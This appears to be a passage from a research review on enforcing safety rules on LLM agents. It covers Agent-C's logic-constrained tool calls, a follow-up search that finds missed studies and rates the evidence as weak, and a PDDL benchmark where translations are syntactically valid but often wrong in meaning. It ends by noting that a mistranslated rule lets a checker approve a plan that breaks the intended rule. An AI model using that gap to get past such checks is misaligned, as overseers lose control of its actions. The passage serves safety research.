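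Agent-C shows that enforcing rules does not have to reduce performance. It translates the rules into logic and restricts the model to generating tool requests that comply with them. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. However, Agent-C replaces one action at a time, which may not help if the agent needs to change its plan several steps earlier.

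The survey's account of enforcement is incomplete. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search, they found ten earlier studies that the first search had missed. One was SafePilot, which prompts the model for a new plan after finding an error. Dantas and colleagues also rate the certainty of most of the survey's main findings as very low, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

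Every formal checker also needs a correct statement of the rule. On one benchmark in the survey, GPT-4o translated planning problems from ordinary language into PDDL. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of the translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. If a model mistranslates a safety rule, a checker can correctly enforce the formal version and still approve a plan that breaks the rule the user intended.
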